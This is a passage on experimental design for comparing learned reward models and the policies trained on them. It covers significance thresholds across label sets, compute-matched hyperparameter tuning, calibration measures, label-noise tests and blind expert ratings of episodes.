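Three reward models, two kinds of reward and ten label sets make 60 policies per learner, plus the controls. Comparing methods within each label set removes much of the variation caused by which episodes were labeled. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 15 points across label sets, the average gap must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level with ten sets, or about 37 points with three.

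A comparison at equal compute should count the compute used for tuning. An ensemble of five takes five training runs, so the other methods should get the same budget for choosing lengthscales or prior precisions. The penalty strength $k$ needs the most care, because tuning it on the true return uses information that someone with 40 labels doesn't have. It should be chosen using held-out labels or other tasks. Hu and colleagues used the same constants in their formula for $k$ in all their experiments.

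Recording each reward model's log likelihood, coverage and variance–error correlation, both on the pool and on episodes from the trained policy, makes it possible to relate the returns to calibration. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) follows part of this plan. It reports the correlation between learned and true rewards alongside the policy's return, and it includes a learner trained on the true reward. It also repeats the test after flipping 10%, 20% and 40% of the preference labels, which is useful because real experts make mistakes too.

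Without a simulator, the expert has to judge the policies, ideally by rating shuffled episodes without knowing which policy produced each one. If ratings of one policy's episodes have a standard deviation of 2, ten episodes from each of two policies give a difference with a standard error of 0.9, so only a gap of about two points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Testing all six combinations of reward model and training reward this way would take 60 ratings, so it makes sense to compare only the best candidate with the policy trained on zeros.
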